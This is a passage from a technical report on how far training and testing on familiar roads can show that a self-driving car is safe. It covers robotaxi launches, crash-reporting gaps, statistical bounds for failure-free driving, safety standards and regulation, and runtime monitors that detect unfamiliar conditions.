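These reports do not define what improved. If Wayve measured the distance between interventions, a 40-fold improvement could mean going from 1 km to 40 km or from 100 km to 4,000 km. Only the second would be impressive, and even that would not be enough for a driverless service.

Wayve presents the US figures as evidence that its model adapts quickly, and 500 hours is little data for a whole country. But if the 40-fold improvement counts from the first US drives, the figures also show a very large generalisation gap, because the model initially performed only a fortieth as well as it did eight weeks later. If the German result uses the same measure, the model's first drives there were still about 13 times worse than its driving in the US after adaptation. Wayve attributes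 the better start in Germany to more varied training data, since the model had by then trained on both British and American roads. This fits the simulator experiments, in which variety helped more than volume, but the German test roads may also have been easier.

The tour shows that one model can operate in hundreds of cities without preparation for each, which few people would have expected of the networks of 2017. Fabris calls it hands-off driving, but Wayve has apparently not published how often a human had to intervene, so we can't tell how well the model drove. Without that number, "a successful drive" has no clear meaning, because the company could count a drive with one intervention as a success while a safety assessor could count it as a possible collision.

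### London, Las Vegas and city-by-city launches

London should be Wayve's most familiar city, because the company has tested there since 2018 (Ziady, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*). Even so, when it opened a taxi service there with Uber on 3 September 2026, every car had a licensed driver behind the wheel. Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). Wayve (2026) says the cars can go anywhere in London except the airports.

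Wayve's Kaity Fischer told CNN that the supervised rides would help build a safety case for removing the drivers. The company therefore doesn't treat eight years of testing in London as enough evidence. It also has to keep the drivers for now because a driverless service needs government approval. In early September, no operator had begun the approval process in London.

The press has described two interventions. During a demonstration two days before the launch, an operator briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben (The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*). Later, a car stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of Whitehall as if it were the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer around it. UA.News attributes this account to users of the service. Both incidents happened in the same small part of central London, where Wayve has had years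 to collect data. The reports don't give the number of trips or kilometres without an intervention, so we can't calculate a rate from them. The Whitehall incident was probably not dangerous, but the car misread an ordinary situation. Knowing the street would not have helped much, because its layout doesn't indicate whether the vehicle ahead is parked or waiting.

By contrast, Alphabet's Waymo maps each area in detail and tests there with human drivers before it offers driverless rides. It has 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Its system combines learned models with detailed maps and other components, so its record is not direct evidence about a purely end-to-end model.

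Motional, a company backed by Hyundai, has just taken a similar step in Las Vegas. It began offering rides through Uber with a human behind the wheel in March 2026 and removed the human in December. Its driverless cars serve only the downtown district, fixed pick-up points on the Strip and some popular shopping and entertainment areas. Motional plans to expand this area, prioritising places with the most demand. The boundaries therefore reflect business as well as safety, so they do not simply show where the cars have proved safe.

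Motional limited its Las Vegas launch to a small area and removed the human operator, while Wayve opened almost all of London and kept one. A small area lets a company test the same junctions many times before the first driverless trip, including with the current software and sensors. These tests are stronger evidence than having recordings of the streets in the training data, but they only cover the area as it was at the time. The company also needs a way to find out about roadworks and closures, and the car needs to handle any that nobody has reported yet.

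Mapping and testing do not prevent all failures in a familiar area. Ziady mentions a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. Even when every lane of a street is mapped, driverless cars can get in the way if an emergency changes how everyone else has to use it. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) cites an April news report that five Waymo cars blocked first responders during a shooting.

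### What crash reports and supervised miles leave out

None of these records allows a fair comparison of crash rates between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Nine FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust would be one every 1.1 million miles if Teslas had driven 10 million miles on FSD in those conditions, but one every 111 million if they had driven a billion. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for its monthly mileage with FSD switched on, but not for mileage in poor visibility, so even a complete answer would not give the crash rate in those conditions.

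An overall crash rate could also hide a weakness in particular conditions. UA.News reports that US robotaxis have fewer accidents than human drivers, according to available statistics. But it also mentions University of Central Florida research that found a fivefold higher accident rate for autonomous vehicles in low light, such as at dawn and dusk.

The crash count also depends on how recently FSD must have been active for a crash to be included. In the letter from Markey's office, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that Tesla's safety statistics include a crash only if FSD was active within five seconds before it. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, and its July letter to Tesla uses 15. If a driver takes control eight seconds before a crash because the car has drifted towards a barrier, Tesla's statistics leave the crash out, while NHTSA would count it under either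 definition. However, a longer window also includes crashes that the driver caused after switching FSD off.

The senators also point out that Tesla compares its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a broader category of crashes in the national data, and compares its relatively new cars with an older national fleet. Both choices make FSD look safer. Tesla may also never receive data from a crash that destroys the car's communication equipment. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

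NHTSA opened an audit (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla took seven months to report the fatal Arizona crash.

Other information is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's answers in the visibility investigation has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asks NHTSA to withhold a presentation on direct photon counting, which includes low-visibility data and details of Tesla's testing. Outsiders would need this evidence to judge whether the technique works. Tesla has also settled a lawsuit over the Arizona crash, so that case will not make the evidence public through a trial.

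Redactions make it hard to learn even basic facts about new crashes. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* reports that Tesla withheld the software version, its description of the crash and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, so outsiders cannot tell whether the car was inside its ODD. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla redacted the reasons. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three cases in November. "Engaged" does not mean that the system caused a crash, or even that it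 was still steering at impact, and the redactions prevent the public from finding out.

In supervised driving, as in the Tartu tests, the safety driver's interventions hide how the car's mistakes would have ended. If Wayve's 15 cars complete their year in London without a crash, the reason could be an excellent driving model or excellent safety drivers. To tell these apart, the company would have to record every intervention and reconstruct what the car would have done without it, for example by continuing the scene in a simulator. It would also have to publish the trips without interventions, along with the weather and the streets. Without this information, nobody outside the company could compare the car's performance on streets it had trained on with its performance elsewhere in the city.

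## What failure-free driving on familiar roads can prove

Suppose a company did publish a record of every kilometre its cars had driven, and the record contained no failures. Depending on the claim, a failure could mean a crash, an injury or a death. The record would put an upper limit on the failure rate, but it would not show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one kilometre. If that chance is always the same and the kilometres are independent, the probability of driving n kilometres without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

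(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The statistician Hanley set out this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains it to surgeons who might take a run of successful operations as proof of safety. After a million failure-free kilometres, the bound is 3 failures per million kilometres. The true rate may be far lower, but a rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures over that distance.

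For rare events, the necessary distances are very large. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

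Fleets have grown since then. On the same schedule, 4,000 cars, the size of Waymo's current fleet, would cover 275 million miles in under four months. But the software, streets and weather would all have to stay the same during that time.

A shorter distance can prove little, as an early Waymo record shows. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) reports no injuries in the first million miles without a human driver. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate is 3 per million miles. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have had a 46% chance of recording no injuries over that distance. The comparison may also be unfair, because the human figure covers all roads and weather. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*,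 a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, criticises comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones.

### When customers drive elsewhere

Suppose a car has driven a million kilometres on familiar routes without a failure, so the bound there is 3 per million. Its owners then do 10% of their driving in conditions the developer never tested, where the car fails once every 10,000 km, or 100 times per million. The overall rate can then be as high as

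0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.7 failures per million km,

which is about four times the claimed bound. Even if the car never fails on the familiar routes, the untested driving alone contributes 10 failures per million. Another ten million kilometres on those routes would not change that. By contrast, 30,000 km in the new conditions would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one failure and so revealing the problem.

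*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives a general formula for tests whose mix of conditions differs from the mix in use. The formula was developed for nuclear protection systems but also applies to driving. Each condition's share of use is divided by the number of failure-free tests in that condition, and the 95% bound on the failure rate is about three times the largest of these ratios. If fog will make up 10% of use and the developer has driven 2,000 km in fog without a failure, the bound is 3 × 0.1 / 2,000, or 150 failures per million km, and more driving in clear air would not lower it. This figure is an upper limit, whereas the earlier fog example was a forecast that assumed known error rates.

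In one example, a rare kind of demand accounts for 6 of 3,000 tests. When its share of use rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the bound rises 40-fold. If the developer adds 300 failure-free tests of that kind, a tenth of the original total, the same change only slightly more than doubles the bound. A small amount of testing in the right conditions can therefore be more useful than a lot of repetition, but the developer has to know which conditions those are.

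### Why 10,000 laps are not a million independent kilometres

A car can also cover a million kilometres by driving 10,000 laps of one 100 km route. Suppose one route in 50 contains a bend the model cannot handle, and only the shape of the bend matters. The first lap shows whether this route has such a bend, and the other 9,999 laps repeat the result. As evidence about other routes, a million kilometres without failure is therefore a sample of one, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of routes where the model fails is 95%.

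Real laps do differ in traffic, light and weather, so they provide some new evidence, at least about this route. Statisticians often describe the remaining similarity by a correlation ρ, and treat m laps as equivalent to

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, the 10,000 laps count as about 99, and no number of laps counts as more than 100. Applying the rule of three to 99 laps raises the bound from 3 to about 300 failures per million km. This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes the precision of averages and not the risk of rare failures. A record without failures also gives no way of estimating ρ.

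When there are some failures or interventions to count, developers can allow for this dependence by resampling whole drives or locations instead of single frames:

1. Group the data by location, keeping all the drives past one place together.
2. Draw groups at random until there are as many as in the original data, allowing the same group to come up more than once.
3. Calculate the failure rate in this new sample.
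4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that do office work, uses this method. It resamples its 76 original tasks 5,000 times and keeps all test cases derived from the same task together.

The choice of resampling group can change the result greatly. Suppose a car drives 50,000 km on each of 20 routes and needs 40 interventions, all on the same route. Resampling by kilometre gives a range of roughly 28 to 53 interventions per million km. Resampling by route gives 0 to 120, because the difficult route may be missing from a sample or appear in it three times. The wider range is appropriate for a claim about new routes. Grouping by drive or by day would be more suitable for a claim about next month on the same 20 routes.

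Resampling does not work when the record contains no failures, because every new sample also has none and the range is zero to zero. The developer can instead resample a measure that does vary, such as the distance to the lane edge, or apply the rule of three to the number of independent places. Under that rule, sixty routes without a failure show that the model fails on at most about 5% of such routes. Both methods require the tested routes to be a fair sample of the routes driven in actual use. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) calls this condition the big "if" of the method.

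### Adding what engineers knew before the drive

The rule of three leaves out what engineers knew about the car before it drove. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it usually requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of this distribution that nobody can justify.

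Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Zhao, Salako and others, requires much less from the assessor. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to road tests, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to changes of city and software. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε, and a tiny failure rate that no real car could go below. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior distribution consistent with these statements gives after the test.

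For failure-free driving, the worst prior puts the rate exactly at ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above the limit p that the developer wants to claim. After n failure-free miles, this gives

confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Each failure-free mile makes it slightly less likely that the car's death rate is higher than the human rate. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many such miles would give 95% confidence that it is not. If we were 90% confident before testing that the car's death rate was at most a hundredth of the human rate, 69 million miles would be enough, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If we were only 10% confident, it would take 476 million.

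In the favourable case, the failure-free miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, so the argument depends mostly on what justified the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A purely end-to-end model has no such subsystem. Having trained the model on the same road would not justify the 90% either, because models in the earlier experiments often failed on roads they had been trained on.

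The same approach can support more modest claims. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how long a fleet can keep driving before the risk of any accident becomes too high. If an assessor is 90% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, a period without accidents supports about 94% confidence in no accidents over five times as much further driving. After one safe year, that much driving takes five years with a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half if the fleet grows steadily. Bishop and colleagues think such confidence is plausible for a vehicle with a simple task in a mine or factory, but not for a car on public roads. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) generalises these predictions of future operation. It also shows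 that the worst prior depends on the prediction, so an assessor cannot use one pessimistic prior for all of them.

### When a clean record lowers confidence

These calculations still assume that miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor assign some probability to failures clustering instead. As failure-free miles accumulate, confidence first rises and then falls, eventually towards zero. A very long clean run is consistent with a safe car, but also with a car that fails often in conditions the test has not reached. If the assessor's original claim allows even a safe car to fail occasionally, the unsafe car eventually becomes the more likely explanation. In this model, a record with a few scattered failures can then support more confidence than a record with none.

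This worst case shows that repetition alone cannot remove the suspicion that the test was too easy, though it does not mean that developers should hope for crashes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find the same rise and fall with a different model of dependence, and note that driving data may cluster by route and weather.

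### A new city, season or software version

Bishop and colleagues warn that summer driving is not a suitable sample for predictions about winter. Strictly, their calculation applies only while the vehicle and its use stay the same. To use the evidence after a change, Zhao and colleagues also ask the assessor how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, enough to support the 95% claim there. The table shows how much further it must drive in City B, also without a death, to support the same claim there.

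| Confidence that City B is no worse than City A | Miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that City B is no worse than City A, City B needs more than twice the distance that City A did, because the assessor has no direct prior confidence about the car's safety there. At 10% or less, the evidence supports no claim about City B. Confidence could easily be that low for a move from dry summer roads to icy ones.

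Driving further without failure in City A reduces the distance needed in City B only up to a point. Beyond that point, the distance needed starts to grow again, because in the worst case the best explanation for so many safe miles is that City A is exceptionally easy. Zhao and colleagues call this "too good to be true". A developer with a perfect record on familiar roads faces the same problem when the car moves to unfamiliar ones.

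The same equations apply to a new software version, but the assessor then has to justify high confidence that it is no worse than the old one. This is difficult for a retrained network, because even retraining on identical data made a large difference in the CARLA experiments.

The latest extension, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), transfers evidence from winter to summer for the same car on the same roads in one city. It counts short traffic scenarios instead of miles. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so it assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off.

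The paper's exact figures need checking because it omits the proof. It reports a worst-case confidence of 84.4% after 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, but a prior that meets all its stated conditions gives 82.7%, which is below that supposed minimum. The more important limitation is that the paper uses evidence from the harder season to support a claim about the easier one. A developer with summer recordings of a bend needs to argue from the easier season to the harder one, where the claim "no worse" is hardest to defend.

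### Ways to reduce the distance

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need methods other than test driving. Several methods reduce the test distance, but each requires an additional assumption.

Simulation lets developers concentrate on rare situations. If a car meets dense fog once every 10,000 km, it would have to drive 30 million km to meet it 3,000 times. A simulator can produce 3,000 encounters in far less time. If the car handles all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is one per 1,000 encounters, or 0.1 fog failures per million km. This assumes that the car fails no more often in real fog than in simulated fog, and that the estimate of how often it meets fog is right. If fog is ten times as common where the car is used, the bound per km is ten times too low.

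Near misses are much more frequent than crashes, so a developer can measure their rate over a shorter distance. To estimate a crash rate from them, the developer must assume a stable ratio between the two. If there are 10 near misses per million km and one in 1,000 becomes a crash, the crash rate is 0.01 per million km. A ratio measured on clear days may be badly wrong in glare, where a car can hit something it never detected, with no earlier warning.

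Interventions by safety drivers are a still weaker substitute because they depend on the driver as well as the car. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers may pay less attention as the car improves, so a falling intervention rate can reflect less careful supervision. A long decline in the rate also doesn't show that the latest update lowered it further.

The log also has to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. In one of their examples, an assessor who distinguishes these two types needs about a thousand times as many further correct decisions to regain the same confidence after a single failure as one who only counts failures.

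Scenario coverage replaces distance driven with a list of situations the car must handle. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that guaranteeing at least five tests in each of 50 very rare classes of situation would add at most 250 tests to a programme of 4,600. The benefit depends on a complete list, a realistic frequency for each class, and representative tests within each class. A class called "lane closure" might contain only sites with cones and a warning sign. In the Fail2Drive tests, removing one of these reduced a model's score to zero.

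## How a safety case should treat the claim that the model has seen the environment

A developer who cannot drive hundreds of millions of kilometres needs other evidence of safety, and the model's familiarity with its environment is an obvious candidate. Written out as premises, the usual argument is:

1. The training data cover environment E.
2. The model did well in tests in E.
3. The vehicle will drive only in E.
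4. The vehicle will therefore be safe in use.

E could be a city district, a stretch of motorway or a bus route. The conclusion also requires that E stay as it was during training and testing, or that someone notice in time when it changes. "E" must also mean the same thing on every line. A developer might train the model on a district's streets, test it there in fair weather, and then run the vehicle there all year. Each premise is then true of a different E, so together they don't show how the vehicle will drive in winter.

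### What the training data cover

A useful record of coverage counts the separate drives for each combination of place and conditions, and gives their dates and the position of the sensors. A list of streets and a list of weather conditions are not enough, because a model can have trained on every street and in every kind of weather without having trained on most of the streets in rain. The combinations matter, since the CIRL network often failed in hard rain at sunset even though it had trained in rain and at sunset.

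Even a complete record shows only what a model could have learned. The model may still steer by the barn, or it may have learned from human drivers to keep going at full speed in glare. The record is most useful for planning tests. Combinations with many recordings still need testing, but a combination without any is a likely weak spot, so the developer should either test it thoroughly or exclude it from use.

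### What tests in familiar places show

The overlap between training and test locations in benchmarks such as NAVSIM is a flaw when the claim is about new streets. But some overlap is appropriate for a vehicle that will stay on its training streets, because the test then resembles how the vehicle will be used. A bus operator needs to know how the bus drives on its own route, and can't fully learn that from results on other routes.

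A test on the familiar route doesn't show whether the model's good driving there depends on something that could change. To find out, the developer also needs to test the model in places left out of training. If it drives equally well in those places, it probably relies on features that roads have in common. If it drives much worse, its good results on the familiar route may not hold if the road layout changes. The safety case should report both results, because the first measures current performance and the second helps to predict performance after a change.

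Both tests have to be closed-loop, with the software and sensors that the developer will use. The safety case also has to put a number on "did well", because even a perfect record over n independent trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence (the rule of three).

### Whether the vehicle stays in E, and whether E stays the same

A geofence, a software boundary on a map, can keep a vehicle inside a district, but conditions there can still change because of fog, low sun or a burst water main. The geofence therefore enforces just the location part of the promise to drive only in E. A person or a system also has to check the weather and the state of the road during every trip.

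A route can also differ from the recordings sooner than a developer might assume, even if each section rarely changes. Suppose a route has 40 sections, and each has a 1% chance per week of a change that matters, such as roadworks or new markings. If the changes are independent, the chance that the whole route stays the same for a week is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Over four weeks, it falls to about 20%.

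People can report some of these changes. A road authority can announce roadworks, and staff can inspect a short route every morning. But the vehicle has to cope by itself with sudden changes that nobody can announce in advance, such as a lorry shedding its load, and training on the old layout is no evidence that it can.

### What restricting the route achieves

Restricting a vehicle to roads its developer has studied is a good, established safety measure. It can remove classes of hazard, such as motorway merges or level crossings. It also makes a low speed limit practical. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle at 20 km/h has only 16% of the energy it has at 50 km/h. On a private site, the operator can also change the environment to suit the vehicle by cutting back hedges or banning parking.

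Training on the same roads often improves performance, as the NAVSIM comparisons showed, and it is sensible for a developer to do this as well as limit the vehicle's speed. But the safety case should claim the two benefits separately, because they last for different lengths of time. A low speed limit protects pedestrians whichever model is driving, and it still protects them when cones appear on the road and the benefit of having trained there may disappear.

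A small operating area also doesn't justify a small training set. In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, training on extra environments made a model more robust with almost no loss of performance on its original roads. A developer can restrict where the vehicle drives and still train it on recordings from many other places, which should help when the familiar route changes.

### What the standards require

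ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a dazzled camera or a network that doesn't recognise an obstacle. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. The developer must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and keep watching for them once the vehicle is in use. Recordings of a road mostly help with the known scenarios. Before the Fail2Drive tests, a road blocked by hay bales was probably an unknown scenario for most developers of CARLA models.

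*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448, even together with the older standard for hardware and software faults, is not enough for Level 3 and above on the industry's six-step scale of automation. At these levels, the system does all the driving under certain conditions and the human need not watch the road. The paper recommends two further standards, one of which is UL 4600.

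UL 4600 is an American standard for safety cases. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) ties each safety case to a particular application in a specified environment. The standard's scope, as given on GlobalSpec, includes the effects of incomplete or biased training and test data. It also covers vehicles that depend on orderly surroundings, but "structure is not assumed to be present by default". If a vehicle can't cope with disorder, its safety case must state that limit explicitly. One example in the text is an emergency in which many injured people call driverless taxis to take them to hospital. The situation would be very different from the one in recordings of the same streets on an ordinary day.

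UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, according to UL. A developer who finds a generalisation gap of ten percentage points therefore has to decide whether the gap is tolerable and defend that decision.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), gives the most detailed method for learned components. It provides a process and templates for the safety argument. The six stages of the process run alongside development, from defining the component's role to integrating it into the vehicle. Developers have to justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and they have to keep the final verification data away from the team that builds the model. The Tartu experiments fell short of this last requirement, because recordings from the test road's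 rally stage influenced which networks the researchers tested.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS, together with the ISO 21448 process, to a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system. The method requires 34 pieces of evidence, even for a component with one narrow task. An end-to-end model is harder to assess. A developer can require a pedestrian detector to find a person at a certain distance and check this on labelled images, but a steering command can't be checked so simply because whether it was good depends on where the car goes next.

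*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS is also limited to offline supervised learning, in which training on labelled examples finishes before use. Behavioural cloning fits this description, but Fang and colleagues' method does not, because it changes the model's weights during the drive.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends road vehicle safety standards to artificial intelligence. It covers both a model's datasets and safety measures during operation, so under this document too, a developer remains responsible for the data after launch.

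### The UN regulation and Britain's rules in late 2026

Regulation No. 185, which the UN forum adopted in June 2026, is not yet in force. United Nations (2026), the official notice of 30 July, gives the parties to a 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect in late January 2027. UN News (2026) had expected the process to take only about a month.

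The forum also adopted the same rules under a 1998 agreement. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, China and Canada voted for this version. It doesn't apply automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process to add some or all of the rules to national law, and must give written reasons if it can't.

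The rules cover systems at Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They therefore don't apply to Tesla's FSD while a driver has to supervise it. A manufacturer has to show that its system's safety is "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, adds that manufacturers must define the ODD, show that they have tested the system sufficiently for it, and investigate and report safety problems after launch.

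These duties address several gaps in the argument from exposure, since the manufacturer has to say what E is and the vehicle has to deal safely with reaching its limits. But the regulation leaves a lot to judgement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes a UN meeting report that describes the rules as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. An approval authority will have to decide whether, say, 300 recorded drives in one district are good evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting guidance on interpreting the rules, so authorities could receive the first applications before they have it.

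In the United States, manufacturers mostly certify their own vehicles. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. It also wants crash reports to state whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, and companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Outsiders could use this information to check the claim that a vehicle drives only in E.

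Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 but is still working out the rules. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The consultation on these principles closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for the complete framework.

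Two of the draft principles are directly relevant to prior exposure. Principle 10 calls for vehicle designs that take account of the territory where they will operate, which is a good reason to train on local roads. It also requires any comparison with human drivers to use data "representative of comparable locations and circumstances", so a company could not fairly compare its record on quiet streets in good weather with a national accident rate. Principle 9 requires a vehicle to recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it might exceed them, so local training alone would not satisfy it.

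The department decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. Instead it proposes to judge how vehicles behave, such as how they respond to hazards or obey temporary restrictions at roadworks. This is more practical than waiting for millions of kilometres of data, but it makes the choice of test situations crucial, because a vehicle that behaves perfectly at roadworks resembling its training data may still fail at others.

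### "The car will know when conditions are unfamiliar"

Developers may answer many of these objections by pointing to a runtime monitor. If the car recognises unfamiliar conditions and stops, gaps in the training data matter less. But the claim that the monitor works needs its own evidence. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, for example, Tesla's visibility warnings came late or not at all.

One common type of monitor tries to rebuild each camera image. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. After training on ordinary driving, it reconstructs familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe an early monitor of this kind called SelfOracle, which works as follows:

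1. The autoencoder trains on images from normal driving.
2. For each image, the system calculates the average squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones.
3. It fits a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, to these errors.
4. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and the system sets the alarm threshold so that 5% of the curve lies above it.
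5. During driving, the system averages the errors of the last few images, so that one odd frame doesn't cause an alarm, and raises the alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

The researchers tested SelfOracle in a simulator with three steering networks on three tracks. The networks could drive several laps without a mistake in normal conditions. The researchers then added darkness, rain, snow or fog, and counted how often the monitor raised an alarm at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table compares two settings of the best version of SelfOracle with a version that predicts the next image from earlier ones, and with an older method, DeepRoad.

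| Monitor (chosen false-alarm rate) | Failures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, best version (5%) | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| SelfOracle, best version (1%) | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| SelfOracle, image prediction (5%) | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad (5%) | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the detailed results give 4.6% for that setting. Each window of driving lasts about three seconds, so 4.6% would mean around 55 false alarms in an hour of normal driving. The stricter setting would produce only two or three, but the monitor would miss 44% of the failures instead of 23%.

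These figures are better treated as historical results than as an estimate for a current car. The researchers made the weather worse gradually, which gave the monitor time to react and, they acknowledge, may explain its early warnings. They also used the same three tracks for training and testing, so the results don't show whether the monitor recognises an unfamiliar road. They ran the monitor on recorded drives, so no car responded to an alarm.

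A sudden obstacle is harder to detect in this way than a change in the weather, because it fills little of the image. If a row of cones takes up 1% of the image and the reconstruction error there is 20 times the usual level, the average error over the whole image rises by only 19%. In an example from Stocco and Calzana, the threshold for 1% false alarms works out at about 70% above the average error. With that threshold, the monitor would not raise an alarm on the winter bend with the closed lane unless the darkness or the wet road had already triggered it.

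Exposure can even make such a monitor less useful. If a developer adds a few foggy drives to the training data, the autoencoder may learn to reconstruct fog well. Because the monitor measures how unusual an image is rather than how badly the model will drive, the alarm then stops even if the driving model has learned very little about driving in fog.

Other monitors estimate the driving model's own uncertainty. One way is to train several networks separately on the same data and compare their steering. If K networks produce the commands a₁ to a_K, with average ā, their disagreement is

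u = (1/K) Σₖ (aₖ − ā)².

A high value suggests that the data don't determine the right answer. But if every recording shows the same barn before the same bend, all K networks may learn to steer by it. If they do, they will all make the same mistake when the barn is gone, so they will still agree.

Aich and colleagues' 2025 result on uncertain frames suggests that uncertainty contains useful information about difficult moments. But it doesn't give the share of failures that an alarm would catch, which a safety case needs.

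The measure of indecision that Fang and colleagues used in 2026 to adapt a model would miss a serious kind of error if it were used as an alarm. It falls to zero when the model's confidence in an object is zero, so a model that completely overlooks a pedestrian appears certain.

A developer who relies on a monitor should report its misses and false alarms separately, for each kind of change it is supposed to detect. The developer also has to show that the vehicle can reach a safe state in the time available. Stopping may be safe on a quiet street but not on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway.

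### A shuttle on a campus loop

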